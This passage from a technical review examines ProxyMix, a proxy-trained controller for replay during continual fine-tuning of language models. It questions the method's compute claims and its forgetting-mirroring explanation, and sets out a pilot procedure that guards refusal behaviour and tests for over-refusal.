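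AC-ODM's proxy also had a minimum useful size, though a lower one. For a 1-billion-parameter target, a controller trained on a 70-million-parameter proxy did worse than one trained directly on the target. Controllers trained on proxies of 160 and 410 million parameters both did better than direct training, with little difference between them. Ma and colleagues expect that difference to grow for larger targets, so the best proxy size for an 8-billion-parameter model may be too small for one with 70 billion.

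### The fifty-fold saving

Shihab and colleagues say that learning the controller on the proxy takes about one-fiftieth of the compute needed to learn it on the target. They count 2.4 target runs for ProxyMix, including the final run, and 121 for the direct method.

These figures don't fit the description of the method. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a practice run on the 410-million-parameter proxy should use about 1/20 of the compute of a run on Llama. Two hundred of them should use as much as about 10 target runs, not 1.4. Small models also tend to use hardware less efficiently, which would push the true figure above 10. Two hundred practice runs on Llama should use as much compute as 200 target runs, not 120.

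For all three proxies, the reported compute is about a seventh of what their size implies. This constant ratio suggests that the practice runs were about a seventh as long as the target run, even though the published algorithm runs the proxy through the whole sequence each time. Shorter runs would be a sensible way to save compute, but they would give the controller even less experience, reducing the earlier estimate of 5,400 practice decisions to fewer than 800.

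If every practice run were full length, ProxyMix would use about as much compute as 11 target runs in total, still about 18 times less than the 201 runs of the direct method. But few developers would consider training a controller directly on the target. Their realistic alternative is a simple rule that needs no practice runs. A developer with enough compute for ten extra runs could try the loss-slope rule with ten different settings on the target itself.

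Using the controller on several target models divides the compute spent on practice among them. With three targets, each one's share would equal about 3.4 target runs if practice is at full length, or 0.5 based on the reported compute. It is less certain that the controller can be reused on other task sequences, partly because it has a fixed number of task slots and must be retrained for a longer sequence.

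The related pretraining methods give mixed evidence on computing time. Yang and colleagues used 1,996 GPU hours for 384 practice runs, about as much as for one of their target runs, and then used the same controller for several models. AC-ODM was 1.47 times as fast overall as the earlier adaptive method when the controller was trained with a 410-million-parameter proxy, and 1.46 times as fast when it was trained during the target run.

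### Why good transfer doesn't prove forgetting mirroring

Shihab and colleagues attribute the transfer to forgetting mirroring. But their controller receives the target's validation losses while the target trains, so it could have learned a general rule, such as "replay whatever is getting worse", that works whether or not the two models' vulnerability rankings agree.

Suppose that normalized loss rises by 0.3 on code and 0.1 on refusals on the proxy, but by 0.1 on code and 0.3 on refusals on the target, so the two models have opposite rankings. A controller that divides replay in proportion to the rise would give 75% of it to code on the proxy and 75% to refusals on the target, and so would transfer perfectly even though the hypothesis was false.

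Conversely, the controller could respond badly even if the rankings match. The proxy and the target might both lose refusals before any other behaviour, but the target's losses might rise in a pattern that never occurred on the proxy.

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that general rules transfer. They trained their controller, Data Mixing Agent, on mixtures of general text and mathematics, then used it without retraining while training a larger model on code. The model averaged 46.3 on general and programming tests, compared with 44.9 and 43.5 for two methods set up specifically for code. The controller had never been trained on code, so its success can't have come from having already learned how code training would affect the model.

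The transfer was incomplete, though. The larger model's general score rose from 52.8 to 54.0 after training on mathematics but fell to 50.9 after training on code. Yang and colleagues conclude that some of what the controller learned was specific to mathematics. They also warn that the controller may do worse after a larger change of subject, such as from mathematics to medicine.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could extend the recorded-schedule test suggested earlier and fine-tune Llama on the same sequence with three sources of replay decisions:

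| Source of replay decisions | What comes from the proxy |
|---|---|
| Frozen controller reading Llama's losses | A rule for responding to losses, and perhaps a memorised schedule |
| Mixtures recorded on the proxy | Which tasks to replay, how much and when |
| The same recording with the old tasks' shares exchanged | How much to replay and when |

If the recorded mixtures worked as well as the controller and clearly better than the exchanged version, that would be good evidence for forgetting mirroring, because the proxy would have correctly shown which tasks Llama needed to replay. If the controller did well but both recorded versions did equally badly, the benefit would come from reacting to Llama's own losses. Longer sequences would give a clearer answer, because the exchange requires at least two old tasks and so has no effect until the third stage.

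A further test would deliberately change the target's ranking. Sheikh's experiments showed that training repeatedly on the same few solutions can make a skill fragile. Researchers could train Llama this way on one task and leave the proxy unchanged. If the controller then gave that task more replay and prevented the extra loss, it would be responding to the target rather than relying on a shared ranking.

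### Where the method is likely to fail

Shihab and colleagues think the main weakness is that the small proxies lack medical and legal knowledge. If a proxy's loss on medical questions barely changes during later training, the controller can learn almost nothing about protecting medical skill.

Average accuracy was lower on the two sequences with the most specialist material (63.4 and 62.3) than on the other three (67.9 to 70.8), but these tasks may be harder for any method. Final forgetting was 10.4 and 9.8 on the specialist sequences, about the same as the 10.3 on the safety-first sequence. The paper gives no separate results for InsCL or the loss-slope rule on the specialist sequences, so it doesn't show whether ProxyMix still outperforms them there.

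Interactions between skills, such as mathematics and code, that occur only in larger models could cause a similar problem, because the controller's training would not have included the resulting pattern of losses. Shihab and colleagues don't measure a specific case.

Noisy or infrequent measurements have a clearer effect:

| Validation losses | Average accuracy | Final forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Every 50 steps | 66.9 | 8.6 |
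| Every 100 steps | 65.8 | 9.5 |
| Every 200 steps | 64.9 | 10.6 |
| Noisy | 64.4 | 11.2 |

With noisy validation losses, ProxyMix's lead over InsCL shrank from 3.4 points to 0.9. InsCL doesn't use these losses, so the noise wouldn't affect it. The researchers don't report how much noise they added, so it's hard to judge whether a developer with a small validation set would face the same problem.

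Because the controller checks only every 200 steps, it makes about two decisions in a stage with 5,000 examples and three passes. It still beat every baseline in that test. Much of its advantage may therefore come from a few well-timed changes in the mixture rather than from closely following the losses. A simple schedule might capture some of this benefit.

When the proxy and target disagree, Shihab and colleagues suggest using a larger proxy, adjusting the controller on the target, or falling back on a cautious policy when the losses become hard to interpret. They tested larger proxies only in the general comparison above and report no tests of the other two remedies.

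Other teams would struggle to check these results. The paper describes a planned public release that would include the exact datasets, prompts and scoring scripts. In June 2026, its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, linked to no model, dataset or demonstration, though the code could be elsewhere. No independent replication seems to be public. A reimplementation could start from the code for AC-ODM, which Ma and colleagues have released.

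### A procedure for trying a transferred controller

A developer should first check whether results on the small model predict results on the large one. A short pilot can test this with much less compute than the controller needs. A pilot on the large model with 500 examples per task instead of 5,000 takes about a tenth of the compute of a full run.

The learning rate needs particular care in the pilot. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web dataset. Raising the learning rate slightly changed which version produced the better model. They then used the small model to rank 23 datasets, with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. This ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each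 dataset.

Running the pilot at a tiny learning rate may not work for forgetting. A training step can raise the loss on old data through conflicting gradients or through curvature. The gradient effect is proportional to the learning rate and the curvature effect to its square, so the gradient effect dominates when the rate is very low. Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes rankings more stable. But a model that has just learned an old task has a gradient near zero on it, so there is little conflict, and curvature can account for most of the early forgetting. A tiny learning rate could therefore hide the damage the pilot is meant to detect. It would be safer to run the pilot at two or three realistic learning rates and distrust any ranking that changes between them.

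The whole procedure could look like this:

1. **Pilot both models.** Fine-tune the proxy and the target on the same shortened sequence, with the same simple replay. Use at least two seeds on the proxy, where repetition is cheap. If later tasks are still unknown, use the most varied data available.

2. **Compare the rankings, including refusal.** Measure every behaviour before training and after each stage. Test refusal on complete answers, with separate results for different kinds of harmful request, because validation loss can miss a change in the opening words. If refusal is among the first things the target loses but not the proxy, don't rely on the controller to protect it, however high the overall correlation is.

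3. **Train the controller on varied sequences.** Change the task order between practice runs and keep some orders for testing. Otherwise, the controller may memorise when each task appears. Report the actual compute used, including validation.

4. **Compare it with a loss-slope rule.** Give the rule the same total amount of replay and the same information about refusals. Run this comparison first on a model of intermediate size, such as 1.4 billion parameters, where several seeds are affordable. If the controller's lead is no larger than the usual difference between seeds, use the rule.

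5. **Set a fallback before the target run.** Keep a minimum share of safety examples whatever the controller chooses, and save the model regularly. If the refusal rate falls too far, return to the last acceptable version and continue with a fixed replay share that worked in the pilot.

6. **Test over-refusal and unfamiliar requests.** Use harmful and harmless prompts that played no part in training or steering the controller.

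The threshold in the fifth step should allow for chance. If a model refuses 80% of 240 harmful prompts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/240), or about 2.6 percentage points. A fall of two points may be due to chance, while a fall of eight points is large enough to act on. Using the same prompts in every test makes smaller changes easier to detect, but the developer also needs a separate set for the final test.

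The minimum safety share can cause needless refusals, as supervised replay did on Mistral, so the fallback needs the same over-refusal test as the controller. The fallback's safety examples should include plainly worded harmless requests with helpful answers.

The developer should compare the target with its original version on both XSTest and the hard OR-Bench prompts in the final test. ProxyMix's safety validation data include direct and indirect harmful requests, role-play, and conversations that approach a harmful request over several turns. A developer who steers the controller with all of these should reserve at least one other style of attack for the final test, because good results on familiar styles may not carry over to a new one.
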